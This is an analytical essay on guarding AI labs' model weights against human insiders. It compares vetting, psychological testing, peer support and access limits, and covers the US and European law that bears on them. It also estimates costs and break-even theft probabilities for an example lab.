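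Judging people by their foreign contacts is better than judging them by their citizenship, but the two methods can flag many of the same people. A Chinese-born researcher who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese citizens. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If the same share held for the example lab's 200 sensitive posts, 140 people might have foreign contacts to explain. Reviewers would need to ask about money, secrecy and requests for information, not just family ties.

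Regulators have so far left the details largely to companies. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers commit to protecting their models against theft and unauthorized access. The code's security measures include background checks on employees and contractors who could access unreleased weights, and training to recognize insider threats. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", but does not specify how they must vet people.

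Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) goes further. It proposes that governments require security programs that are robust to insider threats, regular tests of those programs, and a report to a government agency within 15 days of discovering a theft of weights. Mandatory reports would give the agency a record of incidents that did not lead to a lawsuit or a prosecution. Nobody outside the labs has such a record now.

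Few of these proposals mention support, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* advises labs to ask staff what security rules they could work under, and to offer counseling, ethics advisors and flexible hours to safety, security and threat intelligence teams. The aim is to help people cope with pressure, and the essay does not claim that this would prevent sabotage.

### Eight measures against six kinds of insider

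The tables rate eight measures. Each cell gives the measure's likely effect, the strength of the evidence for it, and the main way the measure fails. "Fair" means researchers have studied similar conduct. "Weak" means the evidence comes from cases, surveys, records or expert opinion. "None" means the rating rests on reasoning alone.

| Measure | Planted agent | Recruited or coerced employee | Thief for gain |
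|---|---|---|---|
| Graded vetting | Small; weak; a state can forge papers | Small; weak; most turn after hiring | Small; weak; many have clean records |
| Continuous vetting | Small; none; records stay clean | Some; weak; secret payments go unrecorded | Small; weak; finds debts, not ambition |
| Psychological assessment | Almost none; none; coached answers | Almost none; weak; the approach comes later | Small; fair; predicts petty theft best |
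| Peer support | None; none; the agent wants no help | Small; none; fear of exposure | Almost none; weak; no distress to relieve |
| Protected self-report, paid leave | None; none; no reason to confess | Some; none; fear of prosecution | Almost none; none; theft may pay more |
| Response to colleagues' concerns | Small; weak; the agent behaves well | Some; weak; colleagues stay silent | Some; weak; looks like ambition |
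| Fair handling of grievances | None; none; loyalty lies elsewhere | Small; weak; money and threats remain | Small; weak; may have no grievance |
| Exit procedures | Small; none; copies before leaving | Small; weak; remembers methods | Some; weak; copies months earlier |

| Measure | Aggrieved employee | Employee acting on conviction | Person in a mental crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded vetting | Small; weak; the grievance comes later | Almost none; none; beliefs are no crime | Small; weak; illness begins later |
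| Continuous vetting | Small; weak; anger leaves no record | Almost none; none; belief leaves no record | Small; weak; misses hidden illness |
| Psychological assessment | Small; fair; events matter more | Almost none; none; the person is healthy | Small; fair; illness is hidden or new |
| Peer support | Small; weak; peers cannot reverse decisions | Almost none; none; sees no need for help | Some; weak; the sickest may not call |
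| Protected self-report, paid leave | Small; none; leave settles nothing | None; none; does not feel unfit | Some; weak; may not recognize illness |
| Response to colleagues' concerns | Some; weak; passes for grumbling | Small; none; flags honest critics | Some; weak; fear of harming a career |
| Fair handling of grievances | Some; fair; studies cover petty theft | Small; none; objects to the work itself | Small; weak; does not treat illness |
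| Exit procedures | Some; weak; acts before leaving | Small; none; copies before resigning | Some; weak; old access still works |

The ratings for psychological assessment have the best evidence behind them, and much of that evidence shows that assessment would do little. Training people to respond to colleagues' concerns may help with every kind of insider, but only if colleagues notice something and speak up. None of the measures does much against a planted agent.

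Limits on access, such as a second person's approval for any transfer of weights, must carry what personnel measures cannot.

### Medical tests, polygraphs and background reports

American law permits most of these measures but restricts when and how a lab can use them. The Americans with Disabilities Act sets different rules for medical examinations at three stages of hiring and employment. Before making a job offer, an employer may not conduct medical examinations or ask about disabilities. After a conditional offer, it may require an examination if it requires one of everyone entering that kind of job. Once the person has started work, an examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity, which generally requires objective evidence that a medical condition is impairing the person's work or making them dangerous.

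Some psychological tests count as medical examinations. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the MMPI was one, even though the employer said it used the test to measure personality. The MMPI is the forerunner of the MMPI-2, the questionnaire that aviation psychologists favor for finding mental disorders. A lab could therefore copy Europe's assessment of fit and teamwork before making a job offer if it avoided clinical tests, but it would have to wait until after the offer to screen for mental illness.

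A yearly clinical questionnaire for existing staff would be much harder to justify. A lab could argue that access to model weights resembles police work, where regulators accept some periodic examinations for public safety. It would then have to explain why the questionnaire was necessary, which would be harder because there is only weak evidence that such tests find dangerous people.

The act also requires employers to keep medical information in separate, confidential files. Managers may learn about restrictions on someone's work, but they generally have no right to a diagnosis. Voluntary, confidential peer support fits these rules well.

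Huxiu reports that some security officers want labs to check employees' finances and social contacts and even to use lie detectors. The law is stricter about polygraphs. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using them to screen applicants or staff. An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft or industrial sabotage, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property involved and the employer reasonably suspects them. The employee can refuse, and the employer cannot dismiss anyone solely for refusing or failing a test. The law therefore largely limits polygraphs to investigations of specific incidents, where the National Research Council found them more useful than in screening.

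Employers can lawfully run background checks but can rarely keep them secret. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment, according to Just Security.

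Lyons has a point, since a planted agent who reads the report learns what the lab knows. But honest candidates who read their reports may find mistakes that would otherwise keep them from being hired. The disclosure rules also apply differently when an employer is investigating suspected misconduct, so they are less of an obstacle once a lab has a specific reason for concern.

Federal law requires employers to get a person's permission before running a credit check and to show that person the report before acting on it. California also restricts these checks but makes an exception for jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover most sensitive posts at a lab. Labs can therefore continuously vet staff for debts, but staff will know about it.

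### Nationality and the government's offer to help

Federal law bars employers from discriminating by national origin. Immigration law separately protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum from most discrimination based on citizenship. Both make exceptions for some genuine national security requirements. A lab can follow a rule that requires a license for a particular person, but it cannot reject every applicant born in China as a precaution.

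Export controls restrict which employees can work with controlled technology. Showing it to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt, but many researchers on work visas are not. Each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while the application is pending. The rules for some less sensitive technology exempt citizens of partner countries, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exemption.

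On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that under these rules it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

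A blanket rule like this is a poor personnel measure. It removed foreign researchers whom nobody suspected, and it would not have affected an American insider such as Robert Hanssen. The episode gives labs a practical reason to know which staff can access which models, because a company that can separate access by task may be able to comply with a future order without cutting off everyone.

About a week before the letter, the government had directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting personnel. Just Security suggests that agencies could keep sensitive information to themselves and send the lab only a recommendation about a person's access. It also suggests that Congress override California's disclosure rules for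 a narrow set of AI jobs.

Intelligence agencies are far more likely than a private firm to recognize a planted agent, so this help could improve labs' defenses where the table shows they are weakest. The risk is that an error in secret information could end an employee's career. A lab could reduce this risk by asking for an independent reviewer who is allowed to see the file, and by moving the employee to other work at the same pay until the review ends. Government vetters should also not judge employees on their lawful political views, or staff may suspect that the checks test loyalty to the administration.

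### European privacy law and whistleblowers

A lab cannot simply apply its American program to staff in Europe. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer needs a legal basis for each use of personal data and may collect only what is necessary. Health data have extra protection, and private employers can process criminal records only where national or EU law allows it. An employee's consent is rarely enough to make the use lawful, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer.

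Under these rules, a lab could justify logging transfers of model weights far more easily than searching private messages. In countries such as Germany, a lab may also need approval for new monitoring from its works council, the elected body that represents staff. The EU's AI Act bans software that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

Whistleblower law limits what a lab can treat as a warning sign. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other California law protects employees in general when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government or their managers. A 2016 federal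 law allows people to give trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

These protections depend heavily on who receives the information. They would not clearly cover an employee who sends restricted files to an outside safety group, as OpenAI says its dismissed researchers did. A trusted internal channel is therefore more important, because an employee who gets no answer inside the company may go to an outside recipient and lose legal protection. Anthropic's updated policy against retaliation, published in March 2026, lets staff ask informally whether something breaks its safety policy. The company has also proposed legislation that would ban contracts that stop people from reporting to the authorities in good faith.

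### A researcher with debts, anger and odd hours

Suppose a researcher with access to the weights has fallen into debt, has become angry at work and logs in at odd hours. The example lab has 5,000 staff, 5 of them dangerous. If one in ten of the harmless staff have serious debts, one in ten are angry and three in ten keep odd hours, and these signs are independent, about 15 harmless people would show all three (4,995 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3). If one of the 5 dangerous staff also did, the researcher would have a 1 in 16 chance of being dangerous.

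But the signs are probably related, because a divorce or a sick child can cause all three. If 1 percent of harmless staff showed them together, the chance would fall to about 1 in 51. That is high enough to justify checking the weights and far too low to justify an accusation. The lab could proceed as follows:

1. The colleague or manager who noticed the change tells a designated contact what they saw and when. They do not guess at a diagnosis or look into the researcher's finances themselves.
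2. The contact brings in the security lead, a personnel manager and an employment lawyer. The lawyer first checks whether the anger concerns a safety complaint. If it does, someone outside the researcher's management chain takes over, because cutting access could be retaliation.
3. The security lead reviews the researcher's access to weights and transfers of data, and may hold new requests for weights for a day or two. The odd hours may match a long training run or a team in another time zone.
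4. If the logs show nothing unusual, the manager talks to the researcher about work and tries to settle the grievance. The manager can ask how things are going, but not whether the researcher is depressed. The manager also explains how to reach peer support, financial advice and paid leave.
5. If the logs show an unexplained transfer, or the researcher makes a threat, the security lead suspends access at once and preserves the evidence. The researcher stays on full pay, gets written reasons and can answer them before a second reviewer. The lawyer decides whether to call the police or the FBI.
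6. If there is objective evidence that illness is affecting the researcher's work, the lab can require an examination by a doctor. The doctor reports only whether the researcher can do the job and with what restrictions.

The order changes when the danger is urgent. If the researcher threatens to delete a model tonight, the security lead acts first and the others review the decision the next morning.

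Each person should know only what their part requires.

| Person | Needs to know | Should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Changes to the researcher's duties or access | Diagnosis, credit report |
| Security lead | Logs, reported conduct, lawful financial checks | Medical records, calls to peer support |
| Peer supporter | Whatever the researcher chooses to say | Details of the security review |
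| Doctor | The job's tasks and the conduct that raised concern | Rumors about loyalty |
| Colleague who reported | That the lab has looked into it | The outcome |

The peer supporter tells no one what was said on a call, or that it took place, unless one of the program's stated exceptions applies. The lab also keeps the name of the colleague who reported the concern confidential, though it cannot promise secrecy if the case reaches court. If the review finds nothing, the security lead restores any suspended access, records the reason for closing the case and sets a date for deleting the file. Without these steps, a difficult few months could count against the researcher in every later decision about promotion or access.

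## What the measures would cost

The US government charges about $6,000 for its most thorough background investigation, which is little compared with an AI researcher's annual pay. Most of the cost of personnel measures at a lab would be staff time, and some of the largest costs would not be invoiced.

### Unit prices

From 1 October 2026, DCSA, the Pentagon agency that runs background investigations for federal employers, charges other agencies $455 for a Tier 3 investigation and $5,890 for Tier 5, the highest of its five standard levels (DCSA, 2025). A newer high-tier investigation, which includes inquiries abroad, costs $6,000, or $6,345 with a decision on whether to trust the person. Continuous vetting costs $83.40 to $94.80 per person a year.

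Automated checks are cheap. DCSA charges $12 for a credit check and $280 for a search of someone's public online posts, but $1,139 for an in-depth interview. A private lab cannot order these services. It would have to pay a commercial firm, which cannot search the same government files and may charge more.

Prices for psychological assessment vary more. Hunter reports in *No evidence for EASA pilot screening plans* that EASA estimated €175 per pilot when it was drafting Europe's rules in about 2016, and that psychologists at a workshop called this unrealistic. The set of tests that the American regulator requires for certain conditions typically costs around €1,500. Hunter worked for the British pilots' union, which opposed the rules, and the American tests are more thorough than an assessment of job fit, so the two prices are better treated as a low and a high estimate.

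EASA revised its cost estimates to market levels after complaints, according to its *Opinion No 14/2016* (2016), which contains its impact assessment of the rules. The assessment also lists low cost-effectiveness as a drawback of random drug testing, because finding one violation among flight crew takes about 2,000 tests. The example lab's imaginary psychological test does slightly better, flagging one dangerous person for every 1,250 tested. At €175 to €1,500 per test, flagging each one would cost between €219,000 and €1.9 million.

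The cost of peer support depends mainly on how much time the peers give. EPPSI's advice implies 25 to 50 peers for a staff of 5,000. If each peer gives ten days a year, one or two psychologists advise them, and an average employee costs the lab $300,000 to $600,000 a year, the program would cost roughly $110 to $400 a year per employee covered.

### Pay and hiring of investigators

Investigators are expensive, and labs are hiring more of them. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, which tracks workforces. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 counterintelligence staff that year and OpenAI had hired 22, each more than double the previous year's number. Anthropic had hired 9 in 2024, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

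At those salaries, Anthropic's 2026 hires alone would cost it $6.6 million to $16.5 million a year. Only part of that would pay for watching staff. Huxiu describes one Anthropic post for a threat-intelligence engineer, paid $320,000 to $405,000, who tracks outside hackers. It describes another for someone who investigates risks among employees.

OpenAI's job advertisements suggest that it now wants more senior insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 it offered $140,000 to $275,000 for an investigator with at least three years' experience. In 2026, according to Huxiu, it offered $230,400 to $500,000, plus stock, for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance. Part of the increase reflects the different job. But a former Secret Service agent told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply, so a lab that starts late may have to pay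 more or train its own investigators.

### Three budgets for the example lab

The first program offers everyone at the example lab peer support and paid leave, and trains staff and case handlers to respond to concerns. The second adds investigations and continuous vetting for the 200 people in sensitive posts. The third is separate and gives all 5,000 staff a psychological test. American law would make that hard to justify for existing staff, so its budget is included mainly for comparison.

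The estimates use the same staff costs as before, $150 to $300 an hour. The low estimate for an investigation uses the government's price, and the high estimate assumes that a private firm charges three times as much. The investigators' cost includes benefits and, in the high estimate, stock. Psychological tests cost €175 or €1,500, converted at $1.15 to the euro and not adjusted for inflation since 2016. The other quantities are guesses that a real lab could replace with its own.

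| Program | Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Peers, 10 days a year each | 25 people: $0.30M | 50 people: $1.20M |
| Support | Psychologists | 1 at $250,000: $0.25M | 2 at $400,000: $0.80M |
| Support | Training for all staff | 1 hour each: $0.75M | 2 hours each: $3.00M |
| Support | Case handlers | 2 at $300,000: $0.60M | 4 at $750,000: $3.00M |
| Support | Paid leave | 50 people, 20 days: $1.20M | 75 people, 40 days: $7.20M |
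| Vetting | Investigations of 200 people | $6,000 each: $1.20M | $18,000 each: $3.60M |
| Vetting | Continuous vetting | $83.40 each: $0.02M | $1,000 each: $0.20M |
| Vetting | Vetting officers | 1 at $300,000: $0.30M | 2 at $750,000: $1.50M |
| Vetting | Time for forms and interviews | 8 hours each: $0.24M | 16 hours each: $0.96M |
| Testing | Tests for 5,000 people | $200 each: $1.00M | $1,725 each: $8.63M |
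| Testing | Time to take the tests | 2 hours each: $1.50M | 6 hours each: $9.00M |
| Testing | Psychologists | 1 at $250,000: $0.25M | 2 at $400,000: $0.80M |
| Testing | Follow-up of 504 flagged people | 2 hours each: $0.15M | 20 hours each: $3.02M |

These items add up to the following totals for the first year.

| Program | Total | Per employee | Per sensitive post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for all | $3.1M–$15.2M | $620–$3,040 | $15,500–$76,000 |
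| Support plus vetting of 200 | $4.9M–$21.5M | $970–$4,290 | $24,000–$107,000 |
| Psychological testing of all | $2.9M–$21.4M | $580–$4,290 | $14,500–$107,000 |

Paid leave is the largest cost of the support program, but a lab with generous sick pay already covers much of it. The second program costs less after the first year. If a fifth of the sensitive posts change hands each year, the lab needs 40 new investigations instead of 200, which saves roughly $1 million to $4 million.

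A lab might also want to run a basic check on everybody. Constantin reports that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, people have tried to get jobs there under false identities. Checking all 5,000 staff would cost just under $1 million at the $197 that DCSA charges for its simplest investigation.

Each of the three programs would cost less than 1 percent of what the lab spends on staff. Companies and associations that commented on EASA's assessment wanted the agency to compare costs with an airline's spending on staff instead of its much larger turnover, but EASA refused. Either comparison shows whether an employer can afford a measure, but not whether the measure is worth the money.

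### Delays, false alarms and lost trust

Waiting for an investigation to finish can cost far more than the investigation itself. The Performance Accountability Council reports that federal investigations for high-risk posts took 82 days on average between April and June 2026. The projected time for the whole process, from start to decision, was 146 days, almost twice the 75-day target. A preliminary decision, which lets people start work sooner, took about 24 days.

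Suppose the example lab fills 40 sensitive posts a year and pays new employees while they wait. If they can do no useful work in that time, a 24-day wait costs about $0.8 million a year at the lower staff cost, and a 146-day wait costs $9.6 million at the higher one. The second figure is $240,000 per hire, 40 times the government's price for the investigation. The lab could avoid most of this cost by starting people on work that doesn't require access to model weights.

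Government help with vetting might not shorten the wait, since the number of cases on hand at DCSA rose from 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter. The wait will also drive away some candidates. The council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government jobs rather than go through vetting, and AI researchers usually have other offers.

False alarms would be the largest hidden cost of testing everyone. EASA left the cost of canceled flights out of its analysis of alcohol tests, and it could treat false alarms as negligible because it put the false-positive rate at 0.04 percent. At that rate, testing 5,000 people would wrongly flag two, while the example lab's psychological test would wrongly flag 500.

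The cost of those 500 depends on how the lab treats them. If it only talks to them and 1 percent resign in annoyance, replacing those five people might cost $750,000, assuming half a year's pay for each. But EASA notes that confirming a positive drug test can take more than 32 days, during which the pilot is not allowed to fly. If the lab suspended all 500 people for 32 days, paying them for that time would cost $26 million at the higher staff cost. If 5 percent then resigned, replacing them at two years' pay each would cost another $30 million.

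Staff who fear a test may also put off seeing a doctor. EASA lists this among the drawbacks of random drug and alcohol testing, which it says may undermine support programs and lead people to hide their problems. If 50 people delayed treatment and each lost ten extra working days as a result, the cost would be $0.6 million. If 250 people each lost 30 days, it would be $18 million. These sums leave out the harm to the people who delay treatment, which matters more.

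Lost trust is the hardest cost to measure. Huxiu reports that before OpenAI dismissed three staff in October 2026, its security team searched their personal phones and found they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. All three deny leaking anything. They wrote in an open letter that the sudden dismissals were destroying a culture of openness that OpenAI had once valued. OpenAI replied that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

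Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now hesitate before they ask a colleague for help or write down a problem. Losing 0.1 percent of working time across the example lab would cost $1.5 million a year, and losing 1 percent could cost $30 million, more than any of the three programs would. Labs already accept some loss of this kind for security. At Meta, even senior vice presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab, according to Constantin's summary of a Financial Times report.

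### Researchers who go elsewhere

The measures would cost much more if a lab treated nationality as a risk. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in July 2023, according to an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group in Washington. A rule based on foreign birth, education or family could affect nearly all of that group, but a rule based on citizenship would affect fewer because the estimate includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

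Such a rule could cover about 140 people in the example lab's sensitive posts. If 5 percent of them left because of it, replacing seven people at half a year's pay each would cost about $1 million. If 20 percent left, replacing 28 people at two years' pay each would cost $34 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of losing candidates who would not apply because of the rule.

China is the largest source of this talent. Just Security cites the Global AI Talent Tracker, by the think tank MacroPolo, which looked at authors of papers at leading AI conferences such as NeurIPS 2024. Some 38 percent of them had taken their first degree in China, compared with 29 percent five years before. The tracker also found that American institutions employ 72 percent of the AI researchers who were educated in China. The 38 percent figure covers conference authors, not staff at American labs, but it suggests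 how much smaller a lab's pool of candidates would be without researchers educated in China.

China is the main alternative for researchers who leave, and its government recruits them through programs such as Qiming. A researcher who moves there brings years of experience, much of which contracts and passwords can't protect. A rule meant to stop know-how from reaching China could therefore lead researchers to take some of it there legally. Vetting based on conduct and contacts would probably drive away fewer people.

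### The chance of theft that would justify each program

For theft, the condition under which a program is worth its cost becomes:

Yearly chance of a serious theft × share of thefts prevented × harm per theft > yearly cost

In the table below, the cost of the vetting program includes delayed hires, and the cost of the testing program includes false alarms, delayed medical care and lost trust. The costs are for a lab that does not treat nationality as a risk. A serious theft does $10 billion of harm in this example.

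The least reliable estimate is the share of thefts that each program would prevent. In its count, Carnegie Mellon linked at most 19 percent of malicious insiders to disgruntlement or outside recruitment. If support and a trained response stopped 5 to 50 percent of those insiders, they would prevent roughly 1 to 10 percent of thefts. Vetting might add 1 to 5 percentage points, but this is a guess.

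The most relevant correlation between test scores and theft is 0.13. At that correlation, a test that flagged a tenth of the staff would flag about 14 percent of the thieves. If the follow-up stopped between a tenth and half of those thieves, the program would prevent 1.4 to 7 percent of thefts.

| Program | Yearly cost | Necessary cut in yearly chance (percentage points) | Share of thefts prevented | Break-even yearly chance |
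|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for all | $3.1M–$15.2M | 0.03–0.15 | 10%–1% | 0.3%–15% |
| Support plus vetting of 200 | $5.6M–$31.1M | 0.06–0.31 | 15%–2% | 0.4%–16% |
| Psychological testing of all | $5.8M–$126M | 0.06–1.26 | 7%–1.4% | 0.8%–90% |

The first figure in each range combines the lowest cost with the best effect, and the second combines the highest cost with the worst effect. Support would be worth its cost if the lab expected at least one serious theft in about 320 years in the best case, or one every seven years in the worst. Counting only the cost and effect it adds, vetting the 200 would break even at a yearly chance of serious theft of 0.5 to 16 percent.

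The result for psychological testing overstates the test's value. Following up 500 people chosen at random would reach 10 percent of the thieves, compared with 14 percent for the test, so less than a third of the thefts that the program prevents can be attributed to the test itself.

The assumed harm from a theft affects the results more than any other assumption. If the harm is $1 billion instead of $10 billion, every break-even chance in the table is ten times higher, and none of the programs can pay for itself at the unfavorable end of its range. If it is $100 billion, every chance is ten times lower. If a lab counted only Gemini Ultra's reported training cost of nearly $200 million, it would need a yearly chance of at least 16 percent to justify even the cheapest version of support.

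That would be a poor measure of harm, since the lab keeps its own copy after a theft and loses mainly its lead over competitors. The public might suffer far more if the thief used the model for attacks. A lab that considers only its own losses may therefore spend less on security than society would want, which is an argument for regulation or public help.

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a serious theft. Suppose five labs had each gone three years without one, and any theft would have become public. Even if each lab's yearly chance had been 18 percent, that record would occur about one time in 20 (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). The lack of known thefts is therefore consistent with almost any figure in the ranges for support and vetting.

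Recent reports suggest that the chance is not negligible. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that drew on court records and more than 20 interviews and found that foreign spies are targeting leading American AI companies more often and more aggressively. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic below level 3 on RAND's scale.

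Weak defenses against hackers make theft more likely and also make personnel measures less valuable, because a state that cannot recruit an employee may hack into the lab instead.

Support could cover its whole cost without preventing any theft, if it persuaded 13 to 21 employees a year not to resign and so saved the cost of replacing them. That is 5 to 8 percent of the 250 people who might need help at any one time. A wellness program like the one tested in Illinois probably wouldn't achieve this, but treatment and paid leave for seriously ill employees might.

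The lab should also compare these programs with limits on access. Suppose the 200 people in sensitive posts each make 50 requests a year to use or move model weights, and a second person spends ten minutes checking each request. The checks would take about 1,700 hours and cost $250,000 to $500,000 a year. If they prevented one theft in ten, they would at least break even if the yearly chance of an attempted theft were 0.05 percent.
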